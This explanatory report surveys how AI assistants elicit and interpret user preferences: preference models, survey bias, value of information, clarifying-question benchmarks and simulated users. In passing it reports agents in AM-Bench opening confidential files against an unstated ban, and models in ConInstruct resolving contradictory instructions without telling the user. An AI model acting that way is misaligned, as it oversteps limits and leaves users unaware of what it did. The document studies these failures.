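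Here r(A) and r(B) are scores for how much the person values each response, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A scores one point higher than B, the person chooses A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. Developers start from the observed choices and look for the scores that make those choices most likely.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula. Preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single score captures everything the person cares about. Only the difference between the two scores affects the choice. Each comparison is independent of the others, and who makes it has no effect.

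The survey evidence most strongly challenges the assumption that judgments are independent. An average response can seem worse right after an excellent one, just as Gingrich seemed less honest when respondents were asked about Dole first. People who interpret "helpful" differently will also choose differently.

Careless answers break the assumption about score differences. Suppose a user strongly prefers the response shown second, but 30% of the time taps the first one without reading it. They will choose their favorite only 70% of the time, however strong the preference. Fitting the formula to these choices gives a lead of just 0.85 points, which makes a strong preference look mild.

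*DIAL* (2026) notes that researchers can extend the model with a term for display order, which amounts to giving the first response a fixed bonus. The bonus sways people who are nearly undecided but has little effect on people with strong preferences. It therefore models a slight lean towards the first response better than it models taps made without reading, which affect both groups equally.

Order may matter less in these comparisons than in survey lists. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people saw pairs of responses in random order and chose the second one almost exactly 50% of the time. The three AI models that judged the same pairs all favored the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. The even split among people is a good reason not to assume a large order bias without measuring it, though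 it doesn't rule out careless answers, since some people may favor the first response and others the second.

A single score is also a poor summary when people care about several things. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), preferences can be circular when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A manager might choose draft A over B for its cost figures, B over C for its length, and C over A for its diagrams. Giving each draft a single score cannot reproduce all three choices.

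Pooling people's choices can create such circles even when each person is consistent. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), three people each rank three answers. Two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. An assistant that serves one person avoids this problem, though the model it runs on may have learned from pooled choices.

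The same formula extends to longer menus, where it implies that adding an option never changes the ratio between the other options' probabilities. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose users are equally split between a chart and a table, and the agent adds the same chart in another color. Most likely, half will still take the table and a quarter will take each chart. When the formula is fitted to those taps, it gives the table a higher score than either chart, although users like charts and tables equally.

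*DeepHalo* (2026) describes two other ways people depart from this assumption. A clearly inferior option makes the one that beats it more attractive, and extreme options make a middle one more attractive. Some people may therefore tap an option called "balanced" because of the options on either side of it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHF and IIA* that the assumption can also lead existing training methods to reward responses that go against people's preferences.

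### Changing people's answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's answers to fit a preference model. Most researchers who find that a model describes people badly try to improve the model instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two models of how people choose between paths in a game. Participants learned the game, in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Both models use the same kind of curve as Bradley-Terry, but they score the paths differently. In the partial return model, a path's score is the number of points collected along it. In the regret model, the score depends on how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best ones available. A path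 with a detour to pick up a coin can therefore rank higher than another under the first model but lower under the second.

Each experiment randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that the researchers steered towards one of the models.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
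| Taught people to work out the score | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught this in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game, which had tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, some people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this wording to favor a third model, based on expected outcomes, but it had no significant effect in that direction. Instead, it shifted people significantly towards regret. Developers who reword a question should therefore check whether the new wording has the effect they intended.

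The groups in all but the first experiment were very small. The statistical tests compared individual choices, and each person made dozens of them, so a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also left out the comparisons that people marked "can't tell", which are some of the cases where people may have had no preference.

They then fitted scores to the choices and checked whether a vehicle guided by those scores would play the game well. For most groups, it did so more often than a vehicle guided by scores from the control group's choices. The exception was the group trained to work out partial return in the same game. Its choices fitted the partial return model better than the control group's but produced a worse vehicle, which the researchers attribute to technical difficulty recovering scores under that model. Whatever the cause, choices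 that fit a model better don't necessarily make it easier to learn what people want.

### Better measurement or just compliance?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change only how people express their underlying values, not the values themselves. This is easiest to accept for the reworded questions. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous in the way that "audience" is. As the researchers point out, winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still have been a mistake. Someone comparing two ticket buyers needs to know whether the question is about the outcome or the decision. A conversational interviewer would clarify this.

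Teaching people to calculate a score is harder to defend as measurement, because their choices will then fit the model whether or not the score reflects anything they care about. The researchers could test for this in the game because they had taught everyone how many points each outcome was worth, but nobody has such a list for a real person's wishes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to instill norms they thought it should have.

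D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that reinforcement learning from human feedback is part survey and part content moderation, because companies tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behavior and then filter out or merge their disagreements. They find that it falls short of survey standards, including the requirement that answers measure what they are supposed to measure.

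Whether the instruction is legitimate depends on what the answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names three possibilities: extension, evidence and authority. If labelers are extending a company's judgment to more cases, the company can reasonably train them to apply its rules. If their answers are evidence of what people want, the same training biases that evidence. If labelers have the authority to decide how a model should behave, training them to give the expected answer takes that authority away.

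An assistant's user is in the last position, at least regarding their own report. If the report is for the board, the assistant can ask "Which draft would you send to the board?" instead of the less precise "Which draft do you prefer?" But it shouldn't teach the user to judge drafts by whatever its scoring model handles best.

### Separating the sources of error

Repeated answers from many people can show where errors come from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, extend the survey researchers' formula of a true value plus error to the labeling of training data. In their framework, a label depends on five things:

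- the meaning of the item that people broadly share
- the labeler's own stable interpretation of it
- how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everyone
- the labeler's general tendencies, such as being strict or missing sarcasm
- passing influences, such as tiredness or distraction

When two people disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, each may be giving a considered answer that they would repeat. Treating their disagreement as noise would then discard a real difference of opinion.

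Chew and colleagues applied the framework to a dataset in which four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the labelers decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

When errors were defined as labels that differed from the consensus, they varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between labelers (0.30) or labeling sessions (0.22). When errors were defined as labels that the labeler later rejected, they varied more between labelers (1.19) than between items (0.05). By the model's estimate, a typical labeler rejected about 7% of their own labels.

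Chew and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that the labelers' stable differences explain this dataset better than a single shared truth does. When people judged one another's labels, items varied almost as much (0.97) as judges did (1.08), and the particular pairing of labeler and judge mattered less (0.48). Judges can differ in strictness even when they agree on what the sentences mean. The estimates of how much people differ are also rough, because there were only four people. Chew and colleagues themselves caution that consistent disagreement doesn't prove there are several valid interpretations.

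To separate the five influences, researchers need several people to answer the same question, each person to answer several questions, and some people to answer the same question again after they have had time to forget their first answer. A tap on "executives" is one person's answer to one question, given once, so it isn't enough to separate them.

The assistant can get some of the information it lacks from other users' answers, which can show that a question is confusing, and from this user's past answers, which can show a habit. A labeler's own interpretation is often a nuisance when a company wants one label for everyone, but an assistant needs to know its user's own interpretation, and other people's answers are little help with that.

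One comparison also leaves a lot of uncertainty, even if the user is attentive. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a formula for how precision increases with repeated choices. Suppose the assistant is estimating a manager's score for charts minus their score for tables, and its estimate starts at zero with a standard deviation of 1. One choice reduces the standard deviation to about 0.89. Reducing it to 0.5 takes at least 12 choices, and they must be independent, which they won't be if the manager remembers earlier answers. The manager may also change their mind between choices, so a different answer isn't always an error.

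### Checking one user's answer

After one answer, an assistant can restate what it thinks the user wants. People tend to agree with a restatement, as Barari and colleagues' respondents did, so a "yes" is weak evidence that it is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users confirm a correct restatement 98% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. If the assistant asks the manager to confirm A, a "yes" raises the probability of A from 0.54 to only 0.66, but a "no" lowers it to about 0.06. The assistant can make a "yes" more informative by stating something that a user with a different audience would object to, such as "I'll leave out the boiler specifications."

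A model can also set out several interpretations side by side, so that the user can reject one as easily as accept it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) pairs each possible interpretation of a request with its own answer. Models in that study did poorly when they wrote a clarifying question without first working out what the request could mean.

Asking for the same information in another form catches only errors that the new form doesn't also cause. If the assistant moves A to the end of the menu and the manager taps it again, they have almost certainly read the menu. But if they misread "audience" the first time, they will probably misread it again, and the probability of A won't rise above 0.89. "Who will use this report after the meeting?" is a better second question because it avoids the word "audience". The assistant still has to decide whether a second question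 is worth the interruption.

Comparing the answer with the request and with past behavior takes no extra effort from the user, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. If the assistant has already used the request to set the prior for A at 0.3, it shouldn't treat the request as new evidence against A after the tap. Past behavior can also be out of date, since a report's readers can change with every request.

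A draft lets the user react to what the assistant understood. In the tests for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a simulated user sees an answer, says whether it matches what they meant and, if not, corrects it in one sentence. Unlike the simulated user, a real user may not know exactly what they meant. Users can also correct only the mistakes they notice, so the assistant should list what the draft leaves out, such as backups.

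*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated users who miscommunicate, change their minds and run out of patience. A rejected proposal used up more patience than a question, so an agent couldn't simply keep guessing. Adding verification to an agent that already tracked the user's requirements changed its success rate from 56.3% to 56.9% in online shopping, from 69.2% to 71.6% in retail customer service and from 57.7% to 57.5% in airline service. These results suggest that verification helps a little at best once an agent tracks what the user has said well, though the benefit surely depends on the type of verification.

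### When the chosen option conflicts with what the user wrote

Suppose the manager's request says that the report is "for the engineers who maintain the boilers", but they then tap "executives". The typed description is better evidence of what they want, even though the tap is more recent and more direct, because people are more likely to tap the wrong option by accident than to type "engineers" by accident.

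When the request and the tap suggest different audiences, the position of the tapped option can determine which to believe. Suppose the request makes the audience 80% likely to be technical staff, 15% executives and 5% general readers, and users behave as in the earlier example. If a user taps "executives" when it is listed first, technical staff are still the most likely audience, at 63%. If it is listed last, the same tap makes executives the most likely, at 76%.

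An agent shouldn't hide the conflict, even when it has a likely guess. The manager may have changed their mind, perhaps because the question reminded them that the board would read the report first. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an agent's question could change what the simulated user wanted without the user saying so. The manager may also have meant both audiences and picked one because the menu allowed only one.

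Models often notice such conflicts without mentioning them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory requirements to 100 detailed instructions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and also of at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When asked to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them in only 45% of cases, either by asking for clarification (36%) or by resolving the conflict itself and saying so (9%). GPT-4o, an older model, responded without mentioning the conflict 97.5% of the time. These contradictions were deliberately unmistakable, and a mismatch between a request and a tap is usually subtler.

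*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts it as a failure if the agent chooses between a user's contradictory statements without asking, or silently uses the latest one. That rule is sensible for a flight date, but for the boiler report, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes, the assistant could also write for the likelier audience and state its assumption at the top: "Written for the engineers, as in your request, although you selected executives."

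If the assistant does ask, it should name both conflicting statements and propose a small change that would resolve the conflict. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) takes this approach to requests for cloud computing services. When someone asks for a kind of network connection that can't span two regions, the system offers a different kind of connection or suggests putting both machines in one region. The user chooses, and the system checks the revised request for new conflicts. For the manager, the equivalent change might be a one-page summary for the board with the engineers' details attached. The assistant should then check for new conflicts too, since a one-page summary may contradict a request for full cost tables.

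Text that a user adds to an option may explain the choice rather than contradict it, as with the note about the caretaker who isn't good with computers. If the text and the choice conflict and one reading would destroy something, the agent should follow the safer reading until the user clarifies. For example, if the manager wrote "don't touch my settings" and then tapped a recommended option that overwrites them, the agent should leave the file alone and ask.

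## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

Every question delays the user, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to improve what it does. Conversational interviewers face a similar choice, since much of their extra time goes on explanations nobody needed. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information:

value of information = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

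The assistant can't know the answer in advance, so it works out what it would do after each possible answer and weights the results by how likely each answer is. It should ask when the value of information outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include taking the user's time, annoying them, and possibly making them check the result less carefully.

### What the boiler question is worth

In the invented example of the boiler report, the assistant's prior probabilities were 0.3 for executives (A), 0.5 for technical staff (B) and 0.2 for general readers (C). Suppose a report for the right audience is worth 1 and any other report is worth 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should write for technical staff, which has an expected value of 0.50.

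If every user reads the menu and picks the right audience 90% of the time, following the answer is worth 0.90, so the question adds 0.40.

Asking about the audience adds less if 30% of users tap the first option without reading. The other 70% pick the right audience 90% of the time, so 63% of all users get the right report this way, whatever the order of the options. Those who don't read get a report for the audience listed first, so the order determines how often their report is right.

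| First option | Expected value after asking | Added by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Executives (A) | 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Technical staff (B) | 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 | 0.28 |
| General readers (C) | 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 | 0.19 |

If the interruption costs the manager the equivalent of 0.25, the question is worth asking only with technical staff first.

A hurried user who taps the first option, "technical staff", gets the report the assistant would have written anyway and loses only a little time. So a menu should generally start with what the assistant would do without an answer. When some mistakes are much worse than others, that default will often be the safest option rather than the most likely one.

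This order makes the menu more useful but the answers more biased. With technical staff first, 63% of users tap that option, although only 50% are writing for technical staff. The bias can also preserve a bad order. If a developer lists executives first, 51% of users will tap "executives" and only 33% "technical staff". A developer who then moves the most-tapped option to the top will leave executives there, even though more users are writing for technical staff.

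The developer can avoid this by showing the options in random order to a small share of users. No option then benefits from its position, and technical staff get the most taps (43%). The menu is slightly worse for these users (an average of 0.73 instead of 0.78), but everyone else can see the most likely audience first.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, restates the well-known result that, apart from the burden of asking, an ideal decision-maker never does worse on average by getting an answer, because it can ignore any answer that shouldn't change its decision. An assistant that takes every tap at face value can do worse by asking. If "general readers" were the first option and more than 57% of users tapped without reading, following the taps would produce worse reports than not asking.

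### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty:

information gain = H(intent) − expected H(intent | answer)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, the assistant multiplies the probability *p* of each possibility by −log₂ *p* and adds up the results. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, the most that a yes/no question can resolve.

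Information gain doesn't depend on what the assistant will do with the answer. Suppose the agent building the gas-meter program thinks the caretaker is equally likely to have an iPhone or an Android phone. Asking about the phone would gain one bit of information. But if the program runs in a web browser, it will work the same on both, so the answer has no value to the agent. The agent also thinks there is a 5% chance that tenants' bills depend on the readings. Asking about the bills would gain at most 0.29 bits, but a "yes" would make the agent add backups. Ranking the questions by value of information therefore puts the bills first, even though the phone question has the higher information gain.

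An agent gains nothing by asking about a fact that wouldn't change its decision, even if the fact is bad news. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to choose the most profitable blend of candy ingredients. The best possible profit is $2,800. An agent that didn't know the new price of glucose syrup would expect $3,250 but choose the same blend, so it doesn't need to ask about that price. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

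### Asking, or acting and being corrected

An assistant can also learn by making a draft and waiting for the user to correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, compares this with asking first:

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = expected value of acting now + expected value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

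REVOIR asks a clarifying question when the value of asking is higher than the value of acting immediately. It estimates both values with a language model, without extra training. In the question-answering test, the model proposes five possible meanings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five candidate questions, predicts how a user with each meaning in mind would reply, and scores the answer it would give next. It evaluates acting immediately in the same way, by predicting how the user would correct it and scoring its next answer. Only messages over a word limit incur a penalty.

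Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. One version ended with the assistant's first answer, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. An AI judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the same word limits for REVOIR and the information-gain version.

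| Method | Questions (score), corrections impossible | Questions + corrections (score), corrections possible |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 (0.550) | 2.4 + 1.2 (0.569) |
| Same method, using information gain | 8.2 (0.529) | 7.8 + 1.5 (0.556) |
| ReAct, which reasons in words before each step | 3.8 (0.541) | 4.5 + 0.6 (0.568) |
| Answering at once | 0 (0.495) | 0 (0.495) |

The three methods that ask questions score similarly. REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks far fewer questions when the user can correct mistakes, while ReAct asks slightly more. Information gain leads to many more questions because it keeps rewarding reduced uncertainty after the answer has stopped improving.

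With GPT-5.4 mini, ReAct rarely asked anything once its reasoning effort was above "low". It apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it answered immediately. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. This worked well in the test because the judge didn't penalize long answers. Listing several answers would also suit a user who can quickly find the right one, but it's less suitable when each answer is long, since few managers would want three complete boiler reports.

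REVOIR did better in simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking about one-fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about as many as an agent that always asked. The gain beyond that level therefore came from the examples of what similar users wanted, which gave REVOIR a better prior.

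The tests simulated inattentive users only by inserting replies such as "Just go with your best guess" at random. REVOIR performed well even when most of the replies were like this. But these replies are easy to recognize as uninformative, whereas a hurried tap can look like a real answer.

Nine people also checked the simulated user by reading conversations and judging whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected the answer. They did not answer the assistant's questions themselves, so the check does not show whether real users would reply as the simulation did.

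### Training models to ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of letting a language model question people freely to find out what they want. GPT-4 questioned participants for up to five minutes, using open questions, yes/no questions or questions about invented cases. It then predicted each participant's judgments about which articles to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when stealing bread is acceptable. Some of the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions.

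GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions in most comparisons, and participants generally found answering them no more demanding than writing a description. The email task shows why a description may not be enough. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but accepted one ending in ".edu" when it came up as a specific case.

This research left the choice of questions to GPT-4's own judgment. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch a customer-service agent at work and step in with a question when necessary. The reward was the increase in the probability that the small model gave to the user's true goal:

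reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

They averaged this over the tokens of the goal. Asking nothing scored zero, and a question that led the model away from the goal scored below zero. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to a specific question, because a more helpful user would have let vague questions score well too.

Across five older agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked about 1.2 questions per task. Qwen3-8B, a larger model without this training, asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the trained model's gain came from airline tasks, but there were only 50 of those, so the gain there amounts to two or three extra successes per agent.

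Allowing more questions helped at first, but after a certain point the success rate leveled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suspect that the extra conversation distracted the agents, though an ideal decision-maker could have ignored the useless answers.

The reward counts every detail of the goal, whether or not it changes what the agent does. This may matter little when the goal is mostly instructions the agent must carry out, such as which flight to cancel. A harder problem is that training requires the true goal, which a company won't have for most real conversations.

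Models may need training to ask good clarifying questions, because instructions alone often fail. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to clarify either questioned every request or asked something too vague to help. A model trained with *CLEAT* (2026), which rewards valuable questions, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and clear instructions.

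### How often models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models that recognize an ambiguous question also ask what the user means. The ten models are now old: six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases, and even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

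The 60% to 80% probably overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would recognize 100% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency, correctly identifying about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. As in surveys, asking whether there is a problem may lead the respondent to find one. The gap between judging and asking is still large, but some of it may come from the wording of the test.

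Newer models ask for clarification more often, but still infrequently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3 on 48 computer tasks with some information removed or made ambiguous. It also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to make an agent ask more without changing the model.

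How many tasks the agents completed depended heavily on what was missing from the instructions. When Huang and colleagues removed the goal, the agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks. When they removed a restriction, such as a ban on opening confidential files, the agents completed 77.5%, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the restriction every time. This is a harsh test, since nobody had told the agents about the restriction, but it shows that an agent can finish a job without any sign that something was missing.

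Huang and colleagues then estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every request for clarification had received a complete answer. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. Like survey respondents, agents seem to ask when they are stuck. But an unstated restriction gives them no reason to suspect a problem, just as an everyday word with an unexpected definition gives respondents none.

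Some of the latest models ask more often. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of long coding conversations, most models asked for the user's input in fewer than 20% of their turns, but Claude Opus 5 did so in about 55%, which helped it work out what the user wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different backgrounds. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%.

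### Asking about the facts that matter

Asking more often helps only if the questions are good. Of the 609 questions that models asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement.

Tang and colleagues' benchmark, Ask2Decide, measures whether agents ask about facts that would change their decision. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and an operator holds the missing facts. In one task, the agent plans a morning's rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, not 11:40 as the records say, and this changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan. The two facts sound equally important, so an agent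 can tell which one matters only by checking them against its plan.

Tang and colleagues used planning tasks because software can calculate what each missing fact is worth. They gave the best plan a loss of 0 and an unworkable one a loss of 1. For each fact, the software compared the situation where the fact holds with the one where it doesn't, and looked for the plan whose worse loss was smallest:

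regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

If the regret is zero, one plan is best either way, so there is no point in asking. This measure is a worst-case counterpart to the value of information, and it requires no probabilities.

A fact's regret can depend on what else the agent knows. In the ride task, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's journey had a regret of 0 by itself but 0.141 once the agent knew the other facts. A method like REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead, could therefore skip a question that becomes important later.

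| Model | Questions per task | Learned facts that change the plan | Learned similar facts that don't | First plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. On most of the larger tasks, even this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these, but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that didn't. Planning was less of a problem. When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable.

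The test may exaggerate the difficulty. Its operator refused general questions such as "Any other constraints?" because a single reply could have revealed everything. A real dispatcher would probably answer such a question, at least in part. Ask2Decide therefore shows how well agents choose specific questions, but agents that can also ask open ones may learn more.

An agent can check whether a specific question is worth asking by making a plan for each likely answer and comparing the plans. If they are the same, it can skip the question. This is easy with planning software, and the agent building the gas-meter program could do something similar. Before asking which phone the caretaker has, it could check whether the answer would change any of the code.

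Allowing more questions has the same limits in database work. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents often stopped asking before resolving every ambiguity in a request. When told to ask ten questions, they asked about 4.8 that addressed a known ambiguity, 2.9 that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

Even good questions don't always help an agent identify what the user wants. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B planning puzzles in which the user had stated only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the user expected, which contained clues to the unstated goals. None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because their instructions were to name the goals.

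When Sikes and Sreedharan told three of the models to ask questions first, it helped in some cases and hurt in others. In puzzles about stacking blocks, the share of cases in which Gemma named the goals exactly rose from 11–13% to 42–47%. In puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen's share fell from 43–52% to 32–37%. After asking, the models were much more likely to add goals the user didn't have. If they read too much into the answers, that would cancel some of the benefit of asking. But some of the answers were misleading, because they came from another language model that sometimes listed every goal and sometimes invented facts.

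### Simulated users know too much and say too much

Developers often test and train agents with a language model playing the user, because real people are slow and expensive. The model is usually given a complete description of what the user wants. A real manager has no such description, and may not know that the gas meter can send its readings automatically, let alone that the agent needs this information.

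To compare simulated users with real ones, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. The participants had notes with the missing facts and could check whether a plan would work. Even so, when the agent proposed a wrong plan, in 43% of their replies they rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. Tang and colleagues then built one that copied the rates they had seen in people, and it left out the fact in 48%.

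Survey researchers would expect people to leave out facts when they don't know that anyone needs them. In the household study, the sister at college came up only because the respondent happened to mention her.

Ask2Decide's participants had an easier task than real users, because someone had already picked out the facts for them. Real users might therefore leave out even more. But a real dispatcher would suffer from a bad plan, and might explain more carefully what was wrong with it. The 43% is good evidence that ordinary simulations reveal too much, but it doesn't measure how often real users will omit a fact.

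A too-helpful simulation can make an agent look worse as well as better. Tang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same 22 tasks with people and with the ordinary simulated operator. Its first plan was unworkable in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% with the simulation. After up to two revisions, the figures were 7.6% and 6.1%. The simulation made the agent's first plans look worse and its recovery from mistakes look better, so a developer can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from every score.

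Simulated users also differ from people in ways that could hide the problems survey researchers worry about most. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and were about twice as likely to use polite phrases. A simulated user that readily asks what "production-ready" means will make the label look safer to use than it is.

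*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) took an experiment that had used GPT-4o as the user, repeated it with people, and got very different results. It names satisficing as one of the human habits that threaten conclusions based only on simulation. Simulated users may also invent details. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added something not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task.

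How well a model simulates users depends on the subject. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's judgments well for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions. A developer should therefore check each new use against a sample of real conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes comparing how much of the information in a conversation comes from the user and from the agent. If simulated users contribute a much larger share than real ones, an agent tested on them may never need to ask a good question.

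Agents should also expect real users to say only that something is wrong. If the dispatcher rejects a plan without explaining why, the agent can look for the assumption that would change the plan most if it were false, and ask about that: "Can vehicle 1 stay out until 11:40?" The dispatcher can answer this without working out which fact the agent is missing.

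## How being asked changes what users do next

A question can affect what people do after they answer it. Suppose the agent building the gas-meter program asks whether the manager plans to look at the readings every week. The manager had never considered it but says yes, and may then be more likely to do it. Answering the agent's questions may also make the manager feel that the agent understands the job, and so check the finished program less carefully. Survey researchers have studied the first effect for decades. The best evidence on the second is a 2026 experiment with an AI assistant.

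### Questions that change behavior

In a study published in 1980, the psychologist S. J. Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% predicted that they would. When actually asked to do it, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. People overestimated how likely they were to agree, but making the prediction seems to have made them more likely to do so.

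*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) recounts this result and reports a new test on voters. On the eve of the 1984 US presidential election, callers asked 60 registered students whether they knew where and when to vote. The callers also asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. Official records showed that 86.7% of this group voted, compared with 61.5% of the others. These figures exclude four students who said they had voted elsewhere. With so few students, the true gap could be from about 3 to 47 percentage points. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a gap of about 10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

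*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz and colleagues, 1993) found the same pattern in shopping. Asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. In a sample of more than 40,000 people, one question about cars raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

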